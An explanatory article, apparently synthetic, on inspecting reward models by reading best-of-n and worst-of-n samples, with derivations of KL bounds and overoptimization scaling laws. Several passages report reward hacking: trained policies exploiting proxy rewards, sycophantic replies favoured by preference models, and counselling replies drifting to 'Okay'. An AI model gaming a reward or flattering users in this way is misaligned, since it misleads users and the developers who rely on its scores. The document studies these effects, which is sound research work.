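# What best-of-n samples reveal about a reward model

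## Reading a reward model through its highest- and lowest-scoring samples

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which estimates how strongly people would prefer that response. Developers of language models use these scores when it is impractical to have people judge every text. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model tends to learn whatever earns a high score, whether or not anyone intended to reward it.

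Best-of-n selection draws n responses to one prompt from a language model, the base policy, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Worst-of-n keeps the one with the lowest score. Neither requires any training. Reading these extremes is an easy way to find out what the reward model favours among responses that the base policy already produces.

### Where the scores come from

Training starts from comparisons, in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Their running example is a question about who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The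 annotator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, but also longer, more hedged and more courteous. The comparison does not record which of these differences led to the choice, and a reward model has to generalise from thousands of labels like it.

The usual statistical link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

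$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of zero between two scores means an even chance that an annotator prefers either answer, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This does not require a vast dataset: *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project that taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, trained its final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept 5,500 for evaluation.

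The formula uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding ten to all of those scores doesn't change the fit to the data. A score of 3.2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to that prompt. This is one reason to inspect a reward model with many responses per prompt instead of one response each to many prompts.

### What accuracy leaves out

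Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts have one right response among four, so guessing scores 25% on them. The paper evaluated more than 100 reward models, and the best in its table averaged 84.1%. That model scored 98.4% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones, but 66.3% on judging whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

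Figures like these tell a developer how often the model picks the right answer in comparisons set up in advance. They don't show what makes it score one acceptable answer above another. Malik and colleagues partly address this with a domain for questions that have several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), which penalizes a reward model if its scores for the right answers vary too widely. But the result is again a percentage, which doesn't show which colour scored highest.

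*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Neither word is a wrong answer, so no accuracy test would have caught the difference.

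Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular language model is likely to write. Training that language model against the reward model then makes very slow progress.

### The procedure

Inspection by best-of-n replaces the benchmark's prepared contrasts with whatever variety the base policy happens to produce.

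1. Fix a prompt.
2. Draw N responses to it from the base policy, independently and with the same settings. This is the pool.
3. Score every response in the pool with the reward model.
4. Sort the pool by score.
5. Read a handful of responses from the top and a handful from the bottom, and write down what the one group has that the other lacks.

Then do it again with other prompts, since a feature that separates the extremes once may be an accident of that pool.

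Nakano and colleagues read a pool of this kind by hand. They drew 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" and found the word "America" or "American" in 20 of them, while only 4 centred on another named culture. Eight answers noted that there is no standard wedding, but two of those meant no standard *American* wedding, and one of the two had the highest score in the pool. They wanted to expose the language model's assumptions, and the count of 20 in 64 does that well. The exercise gives only a hint about the reward model, because it shows one top-scoring answer to one prompt, and the remark about American weddings may have had nothing to do with that answer's score.

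What such a reading finds depends partly on who describes what the top responses share, and that reader can be a language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used one during reinforcement learning. Every five training steps, the language model received 32 responses, two for each of 16 prompts, each labeled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It then proposed undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to reward. The method kept a proposal only if responses to at least two prompts supported it.

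A plausible explanation of a score is often wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why one response had outscored another, then tested each explanation by adding the supposed strength to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both scores moved in the expected direction only 35 to 38% of the time. Some of those failures may come from clumsy rewriting rather than bad explanations, but the features a reader lists are still only hypotheses.

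The prompt set determines which differences can appear among the samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about the capital of France as an example of a prompt whose answers hardly vary. A pool of 64 responses to that question may contain little besides "Paris" in a few wordings. Testing whether a reward model gives flattery higher scores requires prompts in which the user offers something to flatter.

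Sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the base policy's probabilities before each word is drawn. Near zero, all N responses are almost identical, so there is nothing to rank. At high temperatures, odd and broken text fills the bottom of the pool. Nakano and colleagues used 0.8, which they had tuned with human evaluations to get good answers. Baldo and colleagues used 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For inspection, 1 is the natural default because any other value effectively changes the base policy. A comparison between two reward models should use the same temperature for both.

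Reading samples won't reveal that a reward model gives an enormous score to some style of answer if the base policy doesn't write in that style. In a related result, Razin and colleagues showed that the same reward model can give widely different scores to one language model's typical outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. A pool of samples with similar scores is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no strong preferences. Drawing a second pool from a different language model is an easy check.

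### Looking, as against answering

Most people who use best-of-n want a better answer. They trust the reward model, keep one response and discard the rest. Nakano and colleagues used it this way, and human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from their largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The practical problem is the extra generation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$*, in its 2026 formulation, describes a trade-off in which generating more responses raises the expected score, but with diminishing returns.

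Someone inspecting a reward model doesn't yet trust it and doesn't need the answer it selects. The discarded responses are as informative as the selected one, and a bad response with the top score is useful evidence about the reward model, though it would be a failure for someone who wanted a good answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used best-of-n sampling for this kind of inspection. It drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3, used the reward model behind Claude 2 (which the paper calls a "preference model") to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32, and measured how the winners' tendency to tell users what they want to hear changed as the number of responses grew.

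Two other methods optimise the score more strongly than best-of-n sampling. The first trains a language model to raise the score. When Baldo and colleagues did this for clinical counselling, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The second searches freely for the text that maximises the score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this by scoring every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary and by using gradients to guide a search over longer strings.

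### How extreme the winner is

Ranks describe exactly what selection does, whatever scale the scores are on. A response's position is the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy, for the same prompt, scores no higher. A response at position 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base policy writes for that prompt. If no two responses tie, the position of a single random draw is uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of draws fall in the top tenth, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on. Beirami and colleagues use this to reduce best-of-n to drawing n uniform random numbers and keeping the largest.

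The largest of n numbers lies below $t$ only if all n do, which has probability $t^n$. The density is then $n t^{n-1}$, and the mean is

$$\int_0^1 t \cdot n t^{n-1}\, dt = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The winner's average position is 0.8 with n = 4, 0.94 with n = 16, 0.985 with n = 64 and 0.999 with n = 1,000, so most of the increase comes at small n. Individual pools vary, though. A pool of 64 has only a 47% chance of containing a response from the base policy's top 1%, and it takes about 300 draws to raise that chance to 95%.

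In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) express the best-of-n distribution as the base policy's distribution multiplied by $nQ^{n-1}$, where $Q$ is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower than the given response. For n = 64, a response at the very top becomes 64 times as likely, and one in the middle almost never appears. No response becomes more than n times as likely, so the KL divergence between the selected text and the base policy is at most about log n.

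The fraction n/(n+1) is also the win rate, the probability that the selected response outscores one fresh draw. If one of n + 1 draws is set aside at random as the opponent, the top scorer is among the other n with probability n/(n+1). Ties lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a base policy with just two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Half the opponents are also the better response, so with ties counted as half a win, the rate never exceeds 0.75, however large n is. A pool full of identical "Paris" answers behaves much the same way.

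Ranks are convenient for comparing two reward models with different scales, but they omit the size of the gaps between scores. The top response has the same rank whether it beats the median by a large margin or a tiny one, so it helps to keep the raw scores alongside the ranks.

Worst-of-n is best-of-n with every score multiplied by −1, so the selected response's position in the score distribution is the smallest of n uniform draws, with mean 1/(n+1). The same sorted pool provides both the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Baldo and colleagues told their reader to concentrate on above-average responses because training already discourages the others. That reasoning doesn't justify skipping the lowest-scoring responses when inspecting a reward model, since they can reveal that it wrongly penalizes something harmless.

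### Every smaller n from one pool

To estimate how the winner changes as n grows, Nakano and colleagues proposed drawing one pool of N responses, finding the winner of every possible subset of n responses, and averaging over those winners. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this estimator as standard practice for best-of-n curves. It is less wasteful than running best-of-2 many times, then best-of-4 many times, and so on, because a hundred separate runs of best-of-16 take 1,600 responses, none of which are reused for any other n.

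Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from worst to best and take the response of rank k. It wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the k − 1 responses below it, and there are $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ ways to choose those. Its weight in the average is therefore

$$w_k = \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

A pool of four responses contains six pairs when n = 2. The worst response wins none of them, the second-worst wins one, the second-best wins two and the best wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The other columns below follow the same way.

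| Rank (1 = lowest score) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

If only the response of rank 3 contains an apology, the estimated share of winners with an apology is 25% at n = 1, 33% at n = 2, 25% at n = 3 and zero at n = 4. The same method works for any property of a response, such as its length, a human rating or the score from a second reward model. Nakano and colleagues used scores from a second reward model that they had trained on separate comparisons, and the estimate was a good predictor of human preference up to n = 64. For worst-of-n, the ranks are counted from the other end, so the weight becomes $\binom{N-k}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$.

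The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many pools equals the true best-of-n value. OpenAI notes in a post on the mathematics of the method that the same samples can also be used for different values of n. An estimate from a single pool can still be misleading, and more so as n approaches N, because the top response always carries weight n/N. In a pool of 64, that weight is one-sixteenth at n = 4 but one-half at n = 32, where the top two responses together carry about three-quarters. At n = N, the estimate depends on one response per prompt, however large the pool is, and only more prompts or a larger pool for the same n will make it more stable.

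## Why selected text stays within about log n of the base policy

Best-of-n can only return text that the base policy wrote. But a large pool of samples contains some unusual text, and selection can make that text far more common than it was under the base policy. The standard measure of the overall change is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence.

For a fixed prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the base policy writes response $y$, and let $\pi_n(y)$ be the probability that best-of-n returns it. The divergence is

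$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The KL divergence from the base policy is the average, over the responses that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each response. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and a value of zero means that selection changed nothing. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting a small value, which is that a policy close to the base policy should keep most of the base policy's abilities. Someone inspecting a reward model wants a small value because the base policy could then plausibly have produced the winning responses without selection.

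Suppose someone keeps drawing responses until one scores in the top 5%, then returns it. Every response in the top 5% becomes 20 times as likely and every other response becomes impossible, so the divergence from the base policy is log 20, or about 3 nats. Best-of-n does something similar with the top 1/n of responses, which suggests a divergence of log n. OpenAI calls this guess roughly correct. The exact formula gives a value almost one nat smaller.

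### The formula and its values

The position u of a single draw in the base policy's score ranking has density 1, while that of the best of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at position u by $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners:

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du.$$

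Integration by parts turns the integral on the right into $\big[u^n\log u\big]_0^1 - \int_0^1 u^{n-1}du$. The bracket is zero at both ends, which leaves $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The subtracted term arises because a response at the very top becomes n times as likely, but most winners rank a little lower. For the winner, $u^n$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the factor $nu^{n-1}$ is roughly n times a uniform random number. The average logarithm of a uniform random number is −1.

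| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats | Filter with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | top 53% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | top 16% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | top 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | top 0.0045% |

Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 requires about 16 times as much generation and adds 2.7 nats. The last row allows a comparison with OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

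Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with the filter, which they call rewind-and-repeat. At 3.17 nats, the filter needs about 24 draws on average, compared with 64 for best-of-n, but its output beats a fresh draw from the base policy slightly less often (97.9% vs. 98.5%). For inspection, best-of-n has the practical advantage of not needing a score threshold chosen in advance.

### The formula is an upper bound

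Beirami and colleagues showed that log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence, after papers had quoted it as the exact value for several years. The derivation above treats positions as a continuous scale on which every point is a different response. OpenAI's post states the corresponding condition, that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Text never strictly satisfies this, because every response a language model can write has positive probability. Whether this matters depends on how large those probabilities are.

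Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. That response started at one half, so its probability can at most double, and the KL divergence from the base policy can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ keeps growing with n. It gives 0.64 at n = 4, where the true value is 0.46, and 3.17 at n = 64, where the true value is 0.69.

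The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. A response with probability 0.3 occupies a stretch of positions 0.3 long, and best-of-n favours the upper end of that stretch. The formula counts this preference as a change, but the text is the same wherever in the stretch the draw fell. By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes that look identical cannot increase a KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses this inequality in a proof that covers reward models that give several responses the same score and base policies with infinitely many possible outputs. Beirami and colleagues had assumed distinct scores and a finite set of responses.

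The error depends on how often the base policy produces the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)c$, where c is the probability that two independent draws are identical. A pool of n responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the overshoot is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs. If c is one in a million, the overshoot at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, although the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

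The formula is therefore nearly exact when responses vary enough that repeats are unlikely. Gui and colleagues argue that this is normal for language models, which have a vast number of possible responses, each with a low probability. For prompts with short, predictable answers, the formula gives too high a divergence. When Beirami and colleagues tried "What is the capital of France?" on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the formula was already well above their tighter estimates at n = 20. In their artificial examples with L equally likely responses, the true divergence levelled off once n reached about L. Counting duplicates in the pool is an easy way to check which case applies. If there are many, the selected responses are even closer to the base policy than the table indicates.

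### No response becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. It can return a response y only if y appears among the n draws, which happens with probability $1-(1-\pi(y))^n$, and this is never more than $n\pi(y)$. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the base policy, so it cannot exceed log n. The limit on each response is stricter than the limit on the divergence, because an average can hide a few very large changes.

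*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) reaches the same cap through the scores, by deriving the factor $nu^{n-1}$ for very general output spaces. The counting argument doesn't use the scores, so it also holds for worst-of-n, for an excellent or broken reward model, and for a person who reads n responses and picks the funniest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the largest ratio of this kind as one measure of how well a base policy covers another policy. For best-of-n, that measure is at most n.

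The argument works just as well for features, meaning any property that a response either has or lacks, such as an apology, a bulleted list or a compliment to the user. If a feature has base rate p, the chance that a pool of n contains it at all is $1-(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{the selected response has the feature}) \le 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A reward model reaches this ceiling if it scores every response with the feature above every response without it. A reward model that does the reverse selects a response with the feature only when all n responses have it, which happens with probability $p^n$. For every other reward model, the probability of selecting a response with the feature lies between these two values.

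| Base rate of the feature | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% | about 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

A feature can be missing from the winners simply because none of the samples had it. If a reward model values a feature above everything else but only one response in a thousand has it, then only 1.6% of winners will have it at n = 16, and someone who reads the winners for 20 prompts will probably not see it. At n = 1,000, 63% of winners will have it, and the same reader will almost certainly see it. If only one response in a million has the feature, 1,000 samples per prompt give a 0.1% chance that the winner has it, and an even chance requires about 693,000 samples.

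The ceiling also gives a lower bound on how often the base policy produces a feature. Suppose 30% of the winners at n = 16 contain a particular phrase, with enough prompts for this figure to be reliable. Then the phrase's base rate p must satisfy $1-(1-p)^{16} \ge 0.3$, so the base policy writes it in at least 2.2% of responses, however the reward model scores it. This is a useful check on reports of strange behaviour at small n, because a feature that is common among the winners can't be very rare in the base policy.

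### Several responses, many prompts and whole conversations

The procedure in the previous section involves reading a handful of responses from the top of the pool, which is weaker selection than reading only the winner. Suppose one response is picked at random from the top k of n. The expected number of copies of response y in the whole pool is $n\pi(y)$, so the expected number in the top k is no larger, and the probability of picking y is at most $n\pi(y)/k$. No response is more than n/k times as likely as under the base policy, so the divergence is at most log(n/k).

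For the top 5 of 64, the cap is a factor of 12.8 and the bound is 2.55 nats. The average position falls from 0.985 for the winner to 0.954 for a random member of the top five. The texts are slightly less extreme, but having five per prompt makes it easier to recognize an accident in a single text. The same limits apply to the bottom k.

Soft best-of-n replaces the sharp cutoff at k with a random choice weighted by score. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the score and a larger β favours high scores more strongly. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) bounds its KL divergence from the base policy by log n minus the average entropy of those selection probabilities across pools of n responses. Equal probabilities on k responses have entropy log k, so the same expression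 gives log(n/k) for a random pick from the top k. If the top response has all the probability, the entropy is zero and the bound is log n.

Phan and colleagues call log n a crude bound for soft selection, because it keeps growing with n even after the actual divergence has levelled off. They calculated the exact divergence for a toy policy with eight possible outputs. It was fairly small when the reward favoured outputs that were already common, and substantially larger when it favoured rare ones. Anyone who has already scored a pool can estimate their bound from those scores alone.

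Inspection normally covers many prompts, and the headline example is often the highest-scoring response across all of them. With 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, that example is the best of 6,400, so the bound for n = 64 no longer applies to it. The base policy can be treated as picking a prompt and then writing a response, which makes each draw a prompt–response pair. If the prompt is chosen independently for every pair, taking the top item across m prompts with n responses each is exactly best-of-mn selection, and for 6,400 pairs the formula gives 7.8 nats instead of 3.2. If the list of prompts is fixed and each gets n responses, the draws are not identically distributed, but counting copies still shows that selection makes any pair at most mn times as likely as under the base policy. This gives a bound of log(mn), here 8.8 nats.

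The difference is large for rare features. A feature with a base rate of one in a thousand can appear in at most 6.2% of the winners at n = 64, but it has up to a 99.8% chance of appearing in the top item out of 6,400. The cap of mn also applies when a researcher reads all 6,400 responses and quotes the most alarming one, since the counting argument works for any way of choosing. The winners for individual prompts remain ordinary best-of-64 selections unless someone picks among them based on their content. Raw scores for different prompts have no common zero point, so the item with the highest raw score may have won because of its prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score before comparing reduces this problem.

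In a conversation, selection can happen at every turn. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each given what came before, so the logarithms of the ratios add up. Beirami and colleagues use this to show that choosing the best of n at each of T turns allows a divergence of up to

$$T\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

If T varies, the formula uses the average number of turns in the selected conversations. Five turns at n = 16 allow up to 9.2 nats, and a complete conversation can become up to 16⁵, or about a million, times as likely. Each reply is still at most 16 times as likely as under the base policy given the same conversation so far, but earlier selections have already shaped that conversation.

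Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tried this kind of selection on agents that solve programming tasks in a terminal. At each turn, one language model proposed 4 or 8 actions, and a second, stronger model chose which one to carry out. The second model compares the actions directly instead of scoring them, so it is not a reward model, but the bound still holds. For every p, best-of-n raises the probability of the top-scoring fraction p of responses to the ceiling $1-(1-p)^n$, so no other way of choosing one of n draws can produce a larger divergence from the base policy.

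With 4 candidates per turn, the agents averaged about 41 turns per attempt, which allows up to 26 nats of divergence from the base policy. Selecting once among complete attempts would need more than 500 billion of them to reach the same bound, while selecting at every turn took about 164 candidate actions per attempt. With 8 candidates and 34 to 37 turns, the limit is 41 to 44 nats. The actual divergence may have been far lower, particularly if many turns offered near-identical candidates. The agents' behaviour did change considerably. With 4 candidates, attempts took about 40% fewer turns than without selection, and the agents got stuck repeating a failed command less often. An inspector who wants to stay close to the base policy should therefore select once, at the end of a conversation, and one who selects at every turn should account for the number of turns when reporting how strong the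 selection was.

### What a small divergence leaves open

A KL divergence can be small even though one rare feature has become much more common. A policy that raises a feature from one response in a million to one in a hundred, and is otherwise identical to the base policy, has a divergence of only 0.08 nats, less than half the figure for best-of-2. At 3.17 nats, the figure for best-of-64, such a policy could include the feature in 27% of its responses. Best-of-64 can include it in at most 0.0064%, because best-of-n can multiply a feature's probability by at most n. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so a trained policy and a best-of-n sample with equal divergences can produce rare text at very different rates.

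Best-of-n can also make a very large difference to features that are merely uncommon. Mroueh derives bounds for several other measures of distance, including total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any feature. The bound is 47 percentage points at n = 4 and 92 at n = 64. The largest change at n = 64 occurs for a feature with a base rate of 6.4%, which can appear in 98.5% of the winners if the reward model favors it strongly enough. The base policy still writes such texts fairly often, but they are not typical of it.

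Mroueh's bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family whose members put increasing weight on the largest ratios, rise towards log n, which matches the cap. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the base policy's responses instead of the winners, gives a bound of n − 1 − log n, or almost 59 nats at n = 64. This bound is so much larger because best-of-64 hardly ever returns the mediocre responses that make up most of the base policy's output. Low divergence in the usual direction therefore shows that the base policy could have written the winners, but not that they are representative of everything it writes.

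The divergence also doesn't show whether anything recognizable changed. If a reward model gave every possible text a fixed random score and responses rarely repeated, best-of-64 would still have a divergence of 3.17 nats, because the formula depends only on n. Yet the selected responses would be, on average, as long, polite and accurate as ordinary samples. Gui and colleagues found that responses from trained models varied widely in length without a matching difference in estimated divergence. They warn that policies at the same KL level can behave in radically different ways. Finding out how a particular reward model changed the responses requires reading them or measuring their features.

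Selected text can stay close to the base policy and still be poor. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate when the reward model agrees with the true preferences on most pairs of typical responses. In the same setting, a large n can still select poor responses that score well. Errors confined to the highest-scoring 0.1% of responses barely affect agreement on typical pairs, but most of the responses that best-of-1,000 selects come from that 0.1%.

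However, selection can go wrong even when n is small and the reward model's error is on a common output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a base policy with five possible outputs, the most common of which has probability 0.5 and a true value of zero. One of the reward models in the example mistakenly scores that output highest. For best-of-4, the divergence from the base policy works out to only 0.49 nats, but the average true value falls from 0.31 to 0.05. The divergence is small because the base policy already writes that output half the time.

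## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To find out whether selection improves the text, researchers score each selected response twice, once with the proxy reward used to select it and once with a gold reward that they treat as the truth. The selected response's average proxy reward can only rise as n grows. Its gold reward usually rises at first, then levels off and sometimes falls. Overoptimization is the stage at which the gold reward falls while the proxy reward is still rising.

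### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing this curve with human judges is expensive, because measuring small differences at many values of n takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The base policy was usually a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters.

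They found that the average gold reward of the best-of-n winner followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, the gain over the base policy is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Each proxy has its own α and β. The gain initially rises at a rate of α per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that rate declines. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

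The table below works through a hypothetical proxy whose gold reward peaks at n = 64.

| n | d | Gold gain, as a share of the peak | Gold gain per unit of d, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 69% | 78% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 94% | 62% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 87% | 32% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 40% | 11% |

The curve is very flat near its peak, so going from 16 samples to 1,000 barely changes the gold reward, although the proxy reward rises a great deal. With this proxy, n would have to reach almost 900,000 before the winners were no better than ordinary samples.

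Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because many curves that agree up to 6 nats would have diverged by 10 nats.

The proxy's own score was harder to fit, even though selection acts on it directly. Plotted against d, it looks straight but is slightly concave, with a bend at low divergences. A straight line therefore fitted poorly, and curves fitted at low divergences underestimated the proxy score at higher ones. Gao and colleagues left the explanation to future work. The shape must depend on how the proxy's scores are distributed near the top. If the scores were Gaussian, the winner's average score would be 1.28 standard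 deviations per unit of d at n = 2 and 1.35 at n = 60,000, which is nearly a straight line with a slight upward bend. The observed downward bend suggests that very high scores were scarcer than in a Gaussian distribution.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so selecting with them did less to lower the gold reward. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the base policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, but if the result holds more generally, inspecting a reward model with a stronger language model should not much change the n at which the gold reward starts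 to fall.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the true reward rise or fall. If the true reward starts to fall at 10 nats in training, it may therefore start to fall earlier under best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

The main weakness of the set-up is that the gold reward is itself the output of a reward model. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not the gold model's errors in predicting what people prefer. The proxies and the gold model also shared an architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors, which would not show up as overoptimization.

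### How much gain the training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used newer and larger models to look for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The base policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. Pairing these gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. The smallest dataset used to train a proxy had 600 comparisons from two prompts.

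To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used the subset estimator to estimate the average gold reward for n up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average for each proxy, which is the best result a developer could get from it by choosing n perfectly. Doing so would require knowing the gold reward.

Their theory starts from a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent Gaussian gold reward. A prompt makes some of these responses suitable and rules out the rest. The gain over the base policy then satisfies

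$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big)}.$$

- Δ is the gain in average gold reward over the base policy.
- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible responses.
- K is the largest KL divergence from the base policy that is allowed, in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data, counted across all prompts.
- p is the probability that any given response in the collection suits the prompt. It represents how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another, and it is not the base rate of a feature.

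The bound combines two limits. The first, σ√(2K), is the most that a policy within K nats of the base policy can shift the average of a Gaussian quantity, so it applies even when the policy is chosen using the gold reward. At n = 64, K is 3.17 and the limit is 2.52σ. Picking the best of 64 samples by gold reward gains 2.34σ, which is close to the limit.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, a method finds the top response among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian rewards is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Adding 1 inside the logarithm covers the case in which none of them is good.

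Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.001. With 10,000 comparisons, log(1+2pM) is 3.04, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 56. With 300,000 comparisons, it is 6.40, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,630. Thirty times as much data makes it worthwhile to draw about thirty times as many samples, but the maximum gain rises by only 45%.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly attainable. Ranking m responses completely takes about m²/2 comparisons, so 300,000 comparisons can rank about 775 responses. The upper bound allows for 600,000 responses, but taking the logarithm shrinks this difference, so the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2 for large datasets and divergences.

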